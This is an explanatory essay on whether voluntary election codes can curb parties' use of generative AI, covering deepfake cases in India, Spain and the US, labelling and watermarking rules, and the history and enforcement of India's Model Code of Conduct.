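# Can voluntary election codes restrain generative AI use by political actors?

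## What a voluntary election code is, and how campaigns use generative AI

A voluntary election code is a set of campaign rules that binds parties only because they agreed to it. India's version, the Model Code of Conduct (the Code), began in the state of Kerala in 1960. Parties accepted it although no law required them to, and the Election Commission of India (the Commission), the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, later learned to enforce it. In the past few years, election authorities, parties and technology companies have turned to similar commitments to deal with generative AI, software that produces images, speech and video on request.

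Before the April 2026 election in the Indian state of Assam, the local branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs both Assam and India, posted an AI-generated video on its official account without disclosing the use of AI. The video shows Rahul Gandhi and Gaurav Gogoi, two leaders of the rival Congress party, laughing and then running away from a crowd, and ends with the title "70 Years of Neglect". The Election Commission's instructions for that round of elections required parties, leaders and candidates to mark such material with a notice like "AI-Generated". The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* traced at least 19 unlabelled videos from the season and called the unmarked posts on party accounts a direct violation of those instructions.

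The possible responses to the BJP's conduct depend on whether the party broke a promise, a rule or a law, and the word "voluntary" tends to make this unclear.

### Four kinds of rule

The simplest kind of voluntary commitment is a pledge among rivals. On 9 April 2024, ten Europe-wide parties signed a code of conduct for that year's European Parliament elections. The code, described in its text as voluntary, allowed AI-generated content only if it was clearly labelled. One signatory was Identity and Democracy, a far-right grouping. *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, reported that the grouping's French website later published at least three posters with AI images of migrants. Such a pledge has no judge and no penalty. If anything sustains it, it is the understanding that all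 the parties will accept the same limits. A party that spots a breach by a competitor can complain publicly or stop complying.

A company writes and interprets its own AI policy and can change it at short notice, without negotiating with parties. Meta, for example, announced in 2024 that it would add an "AI info" notice to images, audio and video on its platforms under certain conditions, and model developers publish rules on what customers may make. Unlike the co-signatories of a pledge, a company can act directly by taking down a post or refusing a request, but it may not do so. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, reported a finding by the watchdog AlgorithmWatch that companies including OpenAI had not kept to rules against producing realistic images of election candidates.

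Another kind of code is a non-statutory rule with a public enforcer. No legislature enacted it, but breaking it can still have consequences. The Hindu's *What is the model code of conduct?* describes the Indian Code as "not statutory" and as norms that the Commission laid down with the consensus of the parties. The Code began as a pledge among rivals and became a publicly enforced rule over several decades. The labelling instruction that the BJP's Assam branch ignored is more recent. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* reports that the Commission issued it in October 2025 under Article 324 of the constitution, which gives it superintendence, direction and control of elections. The parties' earlier consent therefore helps to explain why the Commission can issue directions on campaign conduct at all, but the Commission did not base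 this instruction on a new promise from them.

A law, finally, binds people whether they agreed or not, but the American record makes it hard to treat law as simply a stronger version of the measures above. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, describes an advertisement by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which AI-generated versions of the sitting governor, Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, stroll through a park and embarrass themselves. New York law requires political communications to disclose such use of AI, but the advertisement did not, and the state's Democratic Party filed a complaint in August 2026. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counted 29 US states with election deepfake laws in effect, and two more, California and Hawaii, whose laws courts had permanently blocked. Free-speech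 objections of that kind apply much less to a promise that a party makes voluntarily, which is one reason to take pledges seriously even where legislators are willing to act.

These arrangements overlap. The "70 Years of Neglect" clip was published without a label, although the Commission's instruction, Meta's policy and new Indian government rules all covered that kind of video. The government rules, in force from 20 February 2026, require platforms to label synthetic media, meaning images, audio or video that AI has made or substantially altered.

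### The Code in outline

The Code applies to all parties and candidates, though the Commission negotiates mainly with recognised parties, which have national or state party status and a reserved election symbol. The Election Commission of India's *Compendium of Instructions On Model Code of Conduct* (2024) sets out its eight parts. Part I, on general conduct, forbids appeals to caste or communal feeling and tells parties to avoid criticism based on "unverified allegations or distortion". Parts II and III deal with meetings and processions, Part IV with polling day, Part V with who may enter a polling booth, and Part VI with the observers to whom candidates can complain. Part VII restricts the party in power, nationally or in a state. For example, ministers may not mix official visits with campaigning, or announce grants once the Commission has announced an election. The Commission wrote Part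 VIII, on manifestos, after a 2013 Supreme Court judgment. The Code takes effect on the day the Commission announces an election and lapses when the election is complete. None of the eight parts mentions AI. The distortion clause comes closest, though Part III also objects to one use of opponents' likenesses, parades with effigies of their leaders.

### What campaigns make

Much of what parties produce with generative AI is illustration. The Quint found reels from the BJP, Congress and the DMK, a party based in Tamil Nadu, that advertised manifestos and welfare schemes, including one about an ancient burial site in Assam gaining UNESCO status. It saw no misinformation in the reels, but they were unlabelled. Parties also use generative AI for satire. Spain's conservative People's Party (PP) posted a parody of a reality show called "Corruption Island", which showed a bare-chested Prime Minister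 Pedro Sánchez and figures linked to his Socialist party in swimwear on a beach. Few viewers would probably have believed that Sánchez had taken part. Dawn reported that the PP removed the parody after the Dominican Republic complained about being used as the setting.

Campaigns also use AI on their own leaders. Software can dub a speech into a language the speaker does not know and adjust the lips to match, or read a script in a clone of the speaker's voice. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's jailed former prime minister, played a speech in his cloned voice at an online rally. In these cases the leader consents and may well stand behind the words, but a listener who thinks the leader actually delivered the speech is still mistaken.

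Invented scenes are pictures of events that never took place, often with no identifiable person in them. Irish Examiner's *How the far right is weaponising AI-generated content in Europe* quotes a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics who found that only far-right parties consistently used photorealistic images of this type in France's 2024 elections. Their use has since spread well beyond the far right. *AI-Generated Videos Used to Manipulate Voters in Kerala Elections*, an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, reports that the BJP, Congress and the Left all used AI videos before Kerala's 2026 vote, including videos of fabricated processions. In Assam, Rizwan (2026), in *The Reel Election*, described an AI-generated young woman who appeared in clips styled like a video blog. The milder examples are nearly indistinguishable from ordinary advertising. Le Couteur (2026), in *Conservatives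 won't be only political party to use AI*, reported that Canada's Conservatives used AI footage in June 2026 to show people queuing at a food bank and losing their homes. A party could have hired actors for the same shots.

The last category is the deepfake, synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never did. The Blakeman advertisement is one. Rizwan's Assam examples include a deepfake of Gogoi reciting Pakistan's national anthem on Republic Day, an Indian national holiday. In October 2026, five weeks before Spain's general election, the PP released a video in which AI versions of people linked to the Socialists confess to taking kickbacks and paying for sex.

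### Why deception is harder to police than labelling

The Spanish video has been argued over at length, though it looks like an easy case for a rule against deception. Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, notes that the video carried an AI notice at the bottom, in tiny and nearly transparent type. Within days it had close to two million views. A government minister called it "a colossal lie" that people unused to AI could easily take for real. The PP invoked the right to satire, according to El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026). One of the people depicted brought a legal complaint, and Sánchez's wife filed one as well, according to Cruz Martín's *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo* (2026). Both sides have a point. Plenty of viewers will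 have got the joke, because people do not normally confess to bribery in a party broadcast, but others scrolling past on a phone probably did not.

Anyone who enforces a ban on deception has to decide what an ordinary voter would have taken the content to be. That decision involves several others, as the Commission's October 2025 advisory shows. According to The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated*, the advisory bars content that is unlawful and that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice, without consent, in a way reasonably likely to mislead voters. A party can contest each of these conditions, and the campaign may be over before anyone rules on them. The advisory also leaves out fabricated processions and invented bloggers, because they misrepresent no particular person's face or voice. It leaves out cloned speeches by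 a party's own leader because the leader agreed to them.

The same advisory contains a labelling rule, under which the notice must cover at least 10 per cent of the visible display or run for the first 10 per cent of an audio clip. An official can check compliance by measuring the notice, without guessing the party's intentions or the viewer's state of mind.

A labelling rule treats the reel about the burial site and the fake anthem clip alike, and it does nothing about a lie told with genuine footage. A label may not prevent harm either, since a viewer can read "AI-Generated" in large letters and still come away with a vague sense that Gogoi is soft on Pakistan. The rule also needs an author who can be held responsible. Many of the Assam clips came from accounts with names like just.assam.vibes. A rule addressed to parties does not cover a proxy account, which campaigns for a party without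 the party officially running it, unless someone can show the connection. The same gap exists in the US, where many state laws cover only political campaigns and leave out social media users, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

Still, of the two, the labelling rule is the one an outsider can audit, provided they can tell which content AI made.

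### Labels and provenance data

A label is a notice that a viewer can see or hear. Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how it was made, and its two main forms are metadata and invisible watermarks. Metadata is a written record inside the file. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the program that makes an image records which tool produced it and what edits followed, then signs the record cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a faint pattern that the generator adds to the pixels or sound and that only a matching detector can read. Metadata is easily lost, often unintentionally, because it is stored separately from the picture itself. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and a messaging app that shrinks a video before sending it writes a new file, which has no metadata unless the app copies it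 across. A watermark is part of the pixels or sound, so it survives most ordinary copying, though heavy compression, cropping or redrawing can weaken it. Someone running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision, can leave the watermark out. Visible marks can also be hidden. Thompson (2025), in *Civil Guard and Army Did NOT Enter The Congress of Deputies*, found copies of a fake clip of Spanish lawmakers under arrest in which someone had placed stickers over the watermark of Sora, the AI tool that made it.

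A missing provenance record therefore doesn't show whether a file was made with AI, which weakens platform policies that depend on such records. Meta's 2024 announcement promised a notice when its systems detect standard AI indicators or when the uploader discloses AI use. That promise doesn't cover a clip that lost its indicators in re-encoding and whose uploader says nothing. Content can also go unlabelled when the indicators survive. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026), a study of French parties' official accounts before the 2026 municipal elections, found that most of their AI content had no label, even where a watermark such as SynthID was present.

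The same study shows how hard it is to judge whether any rule has worked. In 2024 AI Forensics found no labels at all on French parties' AI images; in 2026 it found the majority unlabelled, which suggests that a few now carry one. That might be progress, but it might equally come from platforms' legal duties, from newer software that adds notices by default, or from the later study covering different parties in a different sort of election. Sweeping negative verdicts can also mislead. The report that ANSA covered concluded that voluntary agreements "have not prevented the sharing of political deepfakes" in Europe. That is plainly true, but a code that halved the number of deepfakes would fail the same test. And a party that keeps its pledge may never have planned to do otherwise. For each commitment, whoever made it and whoever enforces it, we need to know whether it changed what parties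 did and how anyone could tell.

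## How India's parties came to accept a code of conduct, 1960 to 2014

The Code began as an arrangement for one state election. India's central government had dismissed Kerala's Communist ministry in 1959 and was running the state when a new election was due in February 1960. According to *India's electoral reform* (2016), a case study by the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that works with governments, a state official drafted a code for what looked like a close race, partly to curb language that could split voters by caste, religion or region. Representatives of the leading parties discussed and approved the draft. No party held state office in Kerala at the time, which may be why the draft covered meetings, processions and speeches but did not restrict ministers.

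### From Kerala to the rest of India

Before the 1962 national election, the Commission sent Kerala's code to every recognised party and asked state governments to get the parties in their states to accept it. According to a 2009 essay in Frontline, an Indian news magazine, parties and candidates "by and large" followed it.

Agreement was harder to reach state by state. Kerala's parties adopted their code again at a conference in December 1966, but other states' conferences in 1966 and 1967 were less successful. The one in Madras, now Tamil Nadu, ended with a seven-member committee of party representatives, and West Bengal's parties failed to reach a consensus. The Commission later said in evidence in the Punjab-Haryana High Court's *Harbans Singh Jalal, Ex-Mla vs Union Of India* (1997), a case about when the Code takes effect, that the parties of Madras, Andhra Pradesh and West Bengal had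 all accepted the code in 1966. Both accounts could be true if the parties met more than once. But by 1997 the Commission was defending the Code as the product of a consensus of all parties, and a failure to agree in any state would have weakened its case.

In 1968 and 1969, before a series of state elections, the chief election commissioner met party leaders in each of those states and urged them to follow a minimum code. A 1974 revision introduced district committees on which party representatives would consider breaches. An accused party would therefore be judged partly by its competitors, some of whom probably faced complaints themselves.

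Sources date the Code differently because it was revised so often. The Commission's evidence in the 1997 case puts its first national circulation in 1968, not 1962. The 2009 Frontline essay dates the Model Code proper to the 1972 elections, and a 2004 Frontline report dates it to 1991. Most of these dates mark an actual reissue of the text. India's parties never accepted all of the Code's present obligations at once. They agreed to a short list of courtesies, which the Commission lengthened every few years.

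For much of this time the list had little force. The Commission later admitted that the Code had long been "more or less a mild appeal". In a separate paper on electoral reform, quoted in the 2009 Frontline essay, it described the Code as "generally lying dormant" in its early years.

### Limits on the party in power

The rules that constrain governments date from September 1979, when a conference between the Commission and the parties led to Part VII. The Lok Sabha's *Code of Conduct for Political Parties* (1986), the record of a question session in the lower house of parliament, reproduces the November 1984 version in full. Under that version, a governing party could not monopolise public grounds or helipads, had to let its rivals use government rest houses, and had to avoid advertising its achievements at public expense. Once the Commission had announced an election, ministers could not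 lay foundation stones or promise roads and drinking water in ways that might influence voters.

The usual explanation for why a party that hoped to govern would agree to this is that it might soon be in opposition. A minister who stops using official aircraft for campaigning loses an advantage today, but gains protection at a later election when a rival controls the aircraft. The trade looks reasonable if the party cannot tell whether it will be in government.

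The date of the conference fits this explanation. Congress had governed India from independence until it lost the 1977 election to the Janata Party, which split in 1979. When the conference met, a caretaker government was in office and an election was due in January 1980. Within three years, most of the leading politicians had been both in government and out of it, and few could have been sure where they would be after the election.

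The parties of 1979 may instead have accepted the Code because a promise that nobody enforces is easy to make and refusing to make it looks bad. They had nearly two decades of experience suggesting that little would happen to them if they broke the Code, so we cannot judge from their agreement alone how much they valued the protection.

Even if they did value it, the bargain is most attractive before an election, when no party knows who will win. Once in office, a party knows which side of the bargain it is on. It gains immediately from breaking the rule, while the harm from rivals doing the same when they take office is years away and may fall on somebody else.

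In March 1986, the law minister, A.K. Sen, welcomed the Code in parliament and said that it rested on a consensus reached with all the parties. Basudeb Acharia, an opposition member, replied that the ruling party often broke it. He said that after elections were announced in Assam, the prime minister had gone to Japan and announced an oil refinery for the state. The junior law minister countered that most complaints had come from West Bengal, "where the other party is in power". Asked how many complaints there had been, he said that he would need notice of the question. Neither side objected to the Code. Each used it to attack the other, and neither could point to any consequence for a party that had broken it.

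### Seshan turns a request into an order

T.N. Seshan, a career civil servant, became chief election commissioner in December 1990, and the Commission reissued the Code in January 1991. Little in Part VII was new. The 1984 text already barred grants "from the time elections are announced", so the early start that governments would fight for the next decade predated Seshan. He changed the Commission's tone by telling parties and governments to observe the Code, where his predecessors had asked them to.

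According to a Centre for Public Impact case study, Seshan built public support for the Commission and then used it to put pressure on the parties. After Rajiv Gandhi, the Congress leader and former prime minister, was assassinated during the 1991 campaign, alarm about political violence made it easier for Seshan to get the extra staff he wanted to monitor campaigns. The case study reports that by 1995, most respondents to a Times of India poll backed his interpretation of the Code.

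Seshan also used the Code to intervene in government business. On 9 January 1995, with five states about to vote, he told the central government that in the Commission's view it should not present the national or railway budget until polling ended on 11 March. Three days later he told reporters that he would use Article 324 if the government ignored him and damaged the purity of the election. He also threatened to postpone the polls. The finance minister, Manmohan Singh, presented the budget on 15 March. On 13 January Seshan asked the state of Bihar to delay putting into effect a law that its assembly had passed and the president had approved.

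The 2009 Frontline essay treats episodes like these as a seizure of power. It is hostile to Seshan throughout, but its argument about consent is harder to dismiss. M.S. Gill, who followed Seshan as chief election commissioner in 1996, described the Code in June 2000 as a "unique voluntary Indian political agreement", and the essay questions how such an agreement can authorise the Commission to give governments orders. Parties that promise each other to behave well have not obviously agreed to let a third body tell a finance minister when to present a budget.

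In evidence to the High Court in 1997, the Commission said that it had held a series of meetings with recognised parties during 1996, and that all of them had stressed the need for the Code and appreciated its efforts to secure compliance. It added that some national parties had asked for the Code to start at least three months before polling, so that governments would have less time to exploit their position. The Commission had an interest in remembering the meetings this way, but the request for a longer period is specific enough to be good evidence that parties were seeking protection. By 1996 they had seen Seshan enforce the Code, so they could no longer assume that a stricter version would not constrain them.

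Gill's methods were gentler than Seshan's. The Centre for Public Impact quotes him as saying that the recognised parties and the Commission were "linked by an umbilical cord" and that neither could exist without the other. But he kept the powers Seshan had claimed, and he inherited an argument about when those powers began.

### Announcement or notification?

The Commission announces the schedule of an Indian election in a press note. Some time later, the president or a state governor legally calls the vote by issuing a notification under the Representation of the People Act of 1951. If the Code starts only at the notification, a government that already knows the polling dates can use the days in between to announce grants and open projects.

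The Supreme Court dealt with the question in passing in 1994, after the government of Andhra Pradesh challenged the Commission's power to enforce the Code. In an interim order on 4 April, the court said that if the Commission thought a state government was breaching the Code in a way that had legal consequences, it was free to ask the court for directions "instead of taking action by itself". On 25 April the court clarified that this restriction applied only until the notification. Asked about it the following month in Rajya Sabha (1994), the upper house of parliament, the central government insisted that the court had not confirmed any power to enforce the Code. Under the orders, the Commission had to go to court during the period when governments were most tempted to make announcements.

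The dispute over when the Code should take effect came to a head in Punjab. On 22 December 1996 the state's Congress government announced a range of welfare schemes at a conference in Ludhiana, some of them to begin on 1 January. The Commission announced the state election on 30 December and told the government by fax that the Code now applied. The governor's notification followed on 13 January. According to Business Standard's *Bhattal Attacks Ec Over Poll Code* (1997), the chief minister, Rajinder Kaur Bhattal, complained that the Commission had become a "super administrator" and that her government had come to a standstill. She wanted the Code to start at notification.

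Her government still obeyed, and told the court it had done so out of respect for a constitutional body. Harbans Singh Jalal, who brought the suit, was a former legislator who had once led the farmers' wing of the Akali Dal, the main opposition party. By his own account, that party's office-bearers had asked the Commission to stop the schemes. The judges refused to suspend the Code while they heard the case, according to Business Standard's *Punjab Hc Refuses To Stay Poll Code*. Punjab voted under it in February.

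The High Court ruled in May 1997, after the election was over, as lawyers on both sides had asked it to do. The central government supported Jalal's legal argument. It said that the Commission's authority under Article 324 covered the conduct of elections, which began with the notification, and it cited Supreme Court cases that dated elections from that point. It also argued that the parties had agreed to the Code for their own guidance, but that the central and state governments had taken no part in writing it. On this view, a promise by the Congress party did not bind the government of Punjab, even when Congress politicians ran it.

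The court rejected this argument. It quoted a passage from an English legal encyclopaedia stating that, for some purposes, an election begins when the contest is "reasonably imminent", before any formal step. The Supreme Court had already quoted the passage with approval. In a 1968 case, a Supreme Court judge had also called spending public money "on the eve of elections" an evil practice even where it was not legally a corrupt one, and the High Court reasoned that the eve of an election must fall before the notification. The court concluded that the Commission could direct everyone, including the party in government, to follow a code the parties had adopted, because Article 324 made the Commission responsible for a free and fair election and the Code contradicted no statute.

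The ruling is weakest on consent. The judges treated the party in power and the government as more or less the same thing, which is realistic about politics but does not really answer the legal objection. Their argument from the central government's own record was stronger. In 1969 the government had declined to regulate ministers' discretionary grants by law, preferring a convention that ministers would ordinarily make none in the three months before polling. It was therefore badly placed to complain that the Code was only a convention.

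The central government appealed to the Supreme Court. The United Front coalition had been in office in Delhi during the Punjab case, and by 2000 a coalition led by the BJP was making the same argument about the code's starting date, as Punjab's Congress ministers had. Parties with little else in common took the same view once they were in office.

The parties found it easier to agree outside government. Iype (2004), in a guide to the Code for the news site Rediff, describes an all-party meeting that the Commission called to settle the row in 2000. Every party, including the BJP, ended up supporting the Commission's position. The government's appeal was still before the court, and the two sides ended it with a written agreement on 16 April 2001. The agreement confirmed that the Code would apply from the announcement, but barred the Commission from making the announcement more than three weeks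 before the notification.

The government and the Commission settled the point in 2001, although some accounts say the Supreme Court decided it. The 2004 Frontline report correctly describes a settlement but gives the period as two weeks instead of three. A court ruling would have established that the Commission had the power to bind governments from the announcement. Instead, the central government accepted that starting date in return for a limit on the Commission. The three-week limit prevents the Commission from announcing an election months ahead and freezing governments' work until polling day. It also ruled out the three-month period that some parties had wanted in 1996.

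### What the agreed date left open

Because the Code now took effect only when the Commission announced the election schedule, the days before the announcement became more valuable to the ruling party. On 27 January 2004 the BJP-led cabinet decided to dissolve the Lok Sabha and hold early elections. The Lok Sabha was dissolved on 6 February, but the Commission did not announce the schedule until 29 February. In between, the government kept running "India Shining", an expensive publicly funded advertising campaign about the country's progress. Opposition parties objected at a meeting with the Commission on 20 February. The prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, correctly replied that the Code was not yet in force. T.S. Krishnamurthy, the new chief election commissioner, offered only his personal view that parties should not use taxpayers' money for electoral advantage.

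The government complied as soon as the announcement came and suspended the campaign. L.K. Advani, the deputy prime minister, had flown to a rally in Karnataka that day in an air force helicopter. The Code came into force before he finished speaking, so he sent the helicopter away and went back by road.

In January 1972, when they were in opposition, Vajpayee and Advani dissented from a parliamentary committee's report and called for a law against ruling parties' abuse of government machinery, according to the 2009 Frontline essay. In office in 2004, they kept to the letter of the Code but made full use of the days before it took effect. Their case supports both parts of the explanation for Part VII, which are that politicians out of office want these limits and that the same politicians in office will respect a clear date but not much beyond it.

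The Election Commission of India closed this gap with a letter to state governments, *Applicability of Model Code of Conduct in cases of premature dissolution* (2018), which applied Part VII from the moment of an early dissolution. This time the Commission relied on an earlier Supreme Court remark that a caretaker government should handle only day-to-day business, rather than on a new agreement with the parties.

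On the morning of 1 March 2006, Kerala's cabinet approved a contract with a Dubai company for a technology park that was supposed to create about 33,000 jobs. The Commission announced the state election that afternoon and then ordered the government to hold the contract back. In *Intelligence Decisions Systems ... vs Chief Election Commissioner* (2006), the Kerala High Court found that the Code could not stop the signing because the cabinet had approved the contract before the announcement. Negotiations had gone on for more than a year, so nothing suggests that the cabinet had rushed, but another government could avoid the Code by approving a contract just before an election is announced.

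As in Punjab, a private party had brought the case, this time a software firm that stood to gain from the park. The judge asked the state's lawyer why the government, which agreed with the firm, had not sued. The lawyer answered that it would not be in keeping with democratic traditions for an elected government to question the Commission's orders on the Code. The government turned out to be right about the law, but it had left the challenge to someone else. By then, deference to the Commission went well beyond anything the parties had agreed to in 1979.

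### Manifestos and the objections of 2013

The next major addition to the Code, a set of guidelines for manifestos, tested whether the parties could still refuse one. A Chennai lawyer had challenged the giveaways promised by Tamil Nadu's two main parties, the DMK and the AIADMK. On 5 July 2013 the Supreme Court held that such promises were not corrupt practices under election law. But it said that handing out free goods "undoubtedly, influences all people" and disturbed free and fair elections to a large degree. The Court asked the Commission to draw up the guidelines in consultation with the parties.

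All six national parties and 24 of the 45 state parties invited met the Commission on 12 August, according to Business Standard (2013). Most of them told the Commission not to interfere. Tandon (2013), in *Parties unite against EC’s proposed ban on freebies*, reported that Congress, the BJP, the Nationalist Congress Party and the two main Communist parties all rejected outside scrutiny. They argued that the constitution lets legislatures spend money for any public purpose and directs the state to reduce inequality, so a party hoping to govern should be free to promise such spending. They also thought it insulting to assume that voters were easily fooled. According to The Hindu, Ravi Shankar Prasad of the BJP told reporters that every party had the right to set out its vision in its manifesto and that the public should judge it.

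The Bahujan Samaj Party was the only national party to oppose giveaways, saying they misled voters and made elections less fair. Two regional parties, from Nagaland and Mizoram, also opposed them.

The Commission had met no refusal this clear over Part VII. The logic of mutual protection applies poorly to manifestos. Every party has a reason to stop whoever governs next from misusing official helicopters, since only a party in office can do so. But any party can promise free televisions, and the opposition may need such promises more because it has no record in government to offer instead. A limit on promises would have restricted every large party at once.

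The Commission added Part VIII in 2014 despite objections from parties. It no longer made a rule conditional on their consent, but the text gives the objectors much of what they had asked for. Part VIII accepts that promising welfare measures is unobjectionable because the constitution expects the state to provide for citizens' welfare, which is close to the parties' own argument. Parties should avoid promises likely to exert undue influence on voters, but that wording leaves them plenty of room. They should also explain the reasoning behind their promises and indicate broadly how they would pay for them. The Commission may have been cautious partly because the Supreme Court had already held such promises lawful. A party can satisfy most of Part VIII by adding a paragraph about funding to its manifesto.

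## How the Election Commission enforces a code that is not law

In *Model Code of Conduct* (2024), a set of training slides for election officials, the Election Commission of India describes the Code as "not enforceable by law" but also states that it can withdraw a party's recognition for breaking it. Both statements are correct. No court can convict a politician of breaching the Code as such, but the Commission can penalise a party or its leaders in several ways, and it has mostly used the milder penalties.

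### Advice, notices and censure

The mildest measure is an advisory letter. On 1 March 2024, shortly before a national election, the Election Commission of India wrote to all parties to complain about the "plummeting level of political discourse" and told them to avoid, among other things, remarks "repugnant to the honour and dignity of women". The Commission needs no special power to send such a letter, and a party faces no immediate penalty for ignoring it, but the party will find it harder to plead ignorance later. When the Commission warned Supriya Shrinate, who ran Congress's social media, to be careful in her public remarks while the Code was in force, it reminded the party's president of the March advisory and asked him to instruct his other campaigners.

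A notice to explain, or show-cause notice, asks a politician or party to say why the Commission should not act against them. It rests on the ordinary legal principle that a public body should hear people before penalising them. In April 2026 the Commission gave the Congress president, Mallikarjun Kharge, 24 hours to answer one. The Wire reported that Jairam Ramesh, a Congress leader, objected to the deadline because Kharge was in the middle of a campaign, and said the Commission had adopted the ruling party's version of events "without any application of mind". It also reported Congress's complaint that the Commission had said nothing about remarks by Narendra Modi, the prime minister, and Amit Shah, the home minister. Because a notice makes headlines during a campaign, the Commission mildly penalises whoever it chooses to send one to.

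If the Commission rejects the explanation, it can publicly censure the offender. Business Standard's *Model code* reported two rulings on the same day in February 2018, both about by-elections in Madhya Pradesh. Yashodhara Raje Scindia of the BJP had said that people who voted for Congress would not get the benefits of government schemes, and the Commission censured her for intimidating voters. The chief minister, Shivraj Singh Chauhan, had promised a bridge over a river, which Part VII forbids. The Commission found a violation and asked him to be "more careful in future". Neither politician faced a penalty beyond some damage to their reputation, and voters had already heard Chauhan's promise.

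Barring a speaker from campaigning is a heavier penalty, since a leader cannot recover lost campaign days. During the 2024 general election the Commission barred the president of the BRS, a regional party that had governed Telangana until the previous December, from public meetings, processions and rallies for 48 hours. No statute provides for such a ban, so the Commission relies on Article 324, as it did for a series of bans in 2019. The Commission listed the BRS case among its prominent actions under the Code, along with its censure of the president of the YSRCP, then the ruling party in Andhra Pradesh, over unverified allegations. Because the Commission chose these examples itself, they show that it can act but not how consistently it does.

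### Moving officials and stopping polls

Section 28A of the Representation of the People Act of 1951 also gives the Commission control over officials while they run elections. Under its instructions, a state needs the Commission's approval to transfer them during the election period, and many officers must leave a district before a vote if it is their home district or they have served there for three of the past four years. These rules aim to stop a governing party from filling key posts with friendly officials. The Commission's 2024 list includes the transfer of the chief executive of a district council in Haryana, after Congress complained that the official was campaigning for a candidate. A transfer can hurt an official's career, but the candidate who benefited may keep the advantage.

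Section 57 of the 1951 Act allows a poll to be adjourned in certain emergencies. According to a case published by Indian Kanoon, a database of judgments, the returning officer, who runs the election locally, reports the adjournment to the Commission, fixes a new date with its approval, and counts no votes until that poll is complete. The petitioner in the case argued that even if the Commission had wider powers to postpone an election, it could not use them arbitrarily or without a hearing. The Commission claimed wider powers in an order that T.N. Seshan signed on 21 May 1991, also on Indian Kanoon, which countermanded an election under the 1951 Act "and all other powers enabling it".

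The best-known cancellation of this period is the by-election in Kalka, a seat in the Haryana assembly. Seshan stopped it before polling, which was due on 19 May 1993. A candidate went to the High Court, which did not hear the Commission before ordering on 29 April that the election continue. In *Chief Election Commissioner Vs. Sat Pal* (1993), decided on 5 May, the Supreme Court of India set that order aside, calling it inappropriate in a matter with "such far-reaching consequences". It sent the case back to the High Court and expressed no view on whether Seshan had acted lawfully. Its order refers to his reasons only as "certain grounds". The case shows that the Commission could stop a by-election and survive a first challenge, but it does not establish that a breach of the Code is a lawful reason to do so.

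Three months later Seshan went much further and suspended every election under the Commission's control, according to a statement to the lower house by the junior law minister, H.R. Bhardwaj (Parliament of India, *Order dated 2 August 1993 of the Chief Election Commissioner*, 1993). This gave ministers reason to take seriously his 1995 threat to postpone state polls. The weakness of this sanction is that it also penalizes candidates who kept to the Code and leaves voters without a representative for longer.

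### Paragraph 16A and the threat to a party's symbol

The Commission's most severe measure against a party is to withdraw its recognition, and with it the reserved symbol by which many voters find the party on the ballot. Seshan gave the Commission this power on 18 February 1994 through the Election Commission of India's *Election Symbols (Reservation and Allotment) Amendment Order, 1994* (1994), which added paragraph 16A to the Symbols Order, the Commission's own 1968 rules on recognising parties and allotting symbols. The change took effect on publication in the official gazette, without a vote in parliament.

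If a recognised party fails to observe the Code or follow the Commission's lawful directions, paragraph 16A allows the Commission to suspend or withdraw its recognition after giving it a chance to explain itself. The Commission may suspend recognition on whatever terms it thinks fit. Judges have accepted this as the remedy for breaches. In a public-interest case filed in 2013, a court quoted the Code's ban on caste and communal appeals and named paragraph 16A as the action available, according to the text published by Verdictum, a legal news site.

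The Commission came closest to using its power over party recognition for a Code breach in late 2003. The 2009 Frontline essay dates the episode to 2004, but newspapers reported it in 2003. *Aircraft land Sonia, Jogi in soup* (Suryamurthy, 2003) reported that a notice of 18 November gave Congress seven days to say why it should keep its national recognition. The Commission had found that Congress leaders, including party president Sonia Gandhi and Chhattisgarh chief minister Ajit Jogi, had used the state's aircraft during the campaign. It counted ten uses after the Code took effect there on 6 October. Its instructions barred everyone except the prime minister from campaigning in state-owned aircraft, even on security grounds. A Congress spokesman denied any violation and asked why the prime minister and his deputy could hire air force planes for the BJP's campaign.

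Chhattisgarh was to vote on 1 December (The Daily Star, *Sonia violated code of conduct*, 2003), but the Commission did not rule until 24 December, by which time Jogi was out of office. *EC censures Amarinder, Ajit Jogi* (Suryamurthy and Satyanarayanan, 2003) reported that the Commission censured Jogi and Amarinder Singh, the Congress chief minister of Punjab, who had combined an official trip to Indore with campaign stops in three other cities. Singh argued that he had seen the Commission's instructions only after it accused him, and the Commission called such pleas "totally unacceptable". He also pointed out that his party had paid Punjab for the aircraft. The Commission replied that repayment did not excuse the breach and ordered the party to cover the full cost of the flights, with taxes and interest. It was "reluctant" to take the "extreme step" of suspending the party's recognition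 because Congress had repeatedly promised to follow the Code and these were first violations.

That decision was probably sensible. A national election was only months away, and taking away the main opposition party's symbol over a few flights would have distorted it far more than the flights had. But the same reasoning would protect any large party in almost any year. A threat is of limited use when the Commission cannot sensibly carry it out against the parties most able to abuse power, although Congress took this one seriously enough to promise good behaviour.

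The Commission has carried out the threat at least once. In June 2015 it suspended its recognition of the National People's Party (NPP), a state party in Meghalaya and an ally of the national government, for failing to file its spending statement for the 2014 general election. Deccan Herald reported that the Commission had never before suspended a party under the Symbols Order for ignoring its directions. The statement was due in August 2014. The Commission had sent two reminders and a show-cause notice, and the party had missed two further deadlines it had requested. An official said the suspension could end once the party filed a proper statement. The Commission recognised the NPP as a national party in 2019, according to Business Standard's *NPP gets national party status*.

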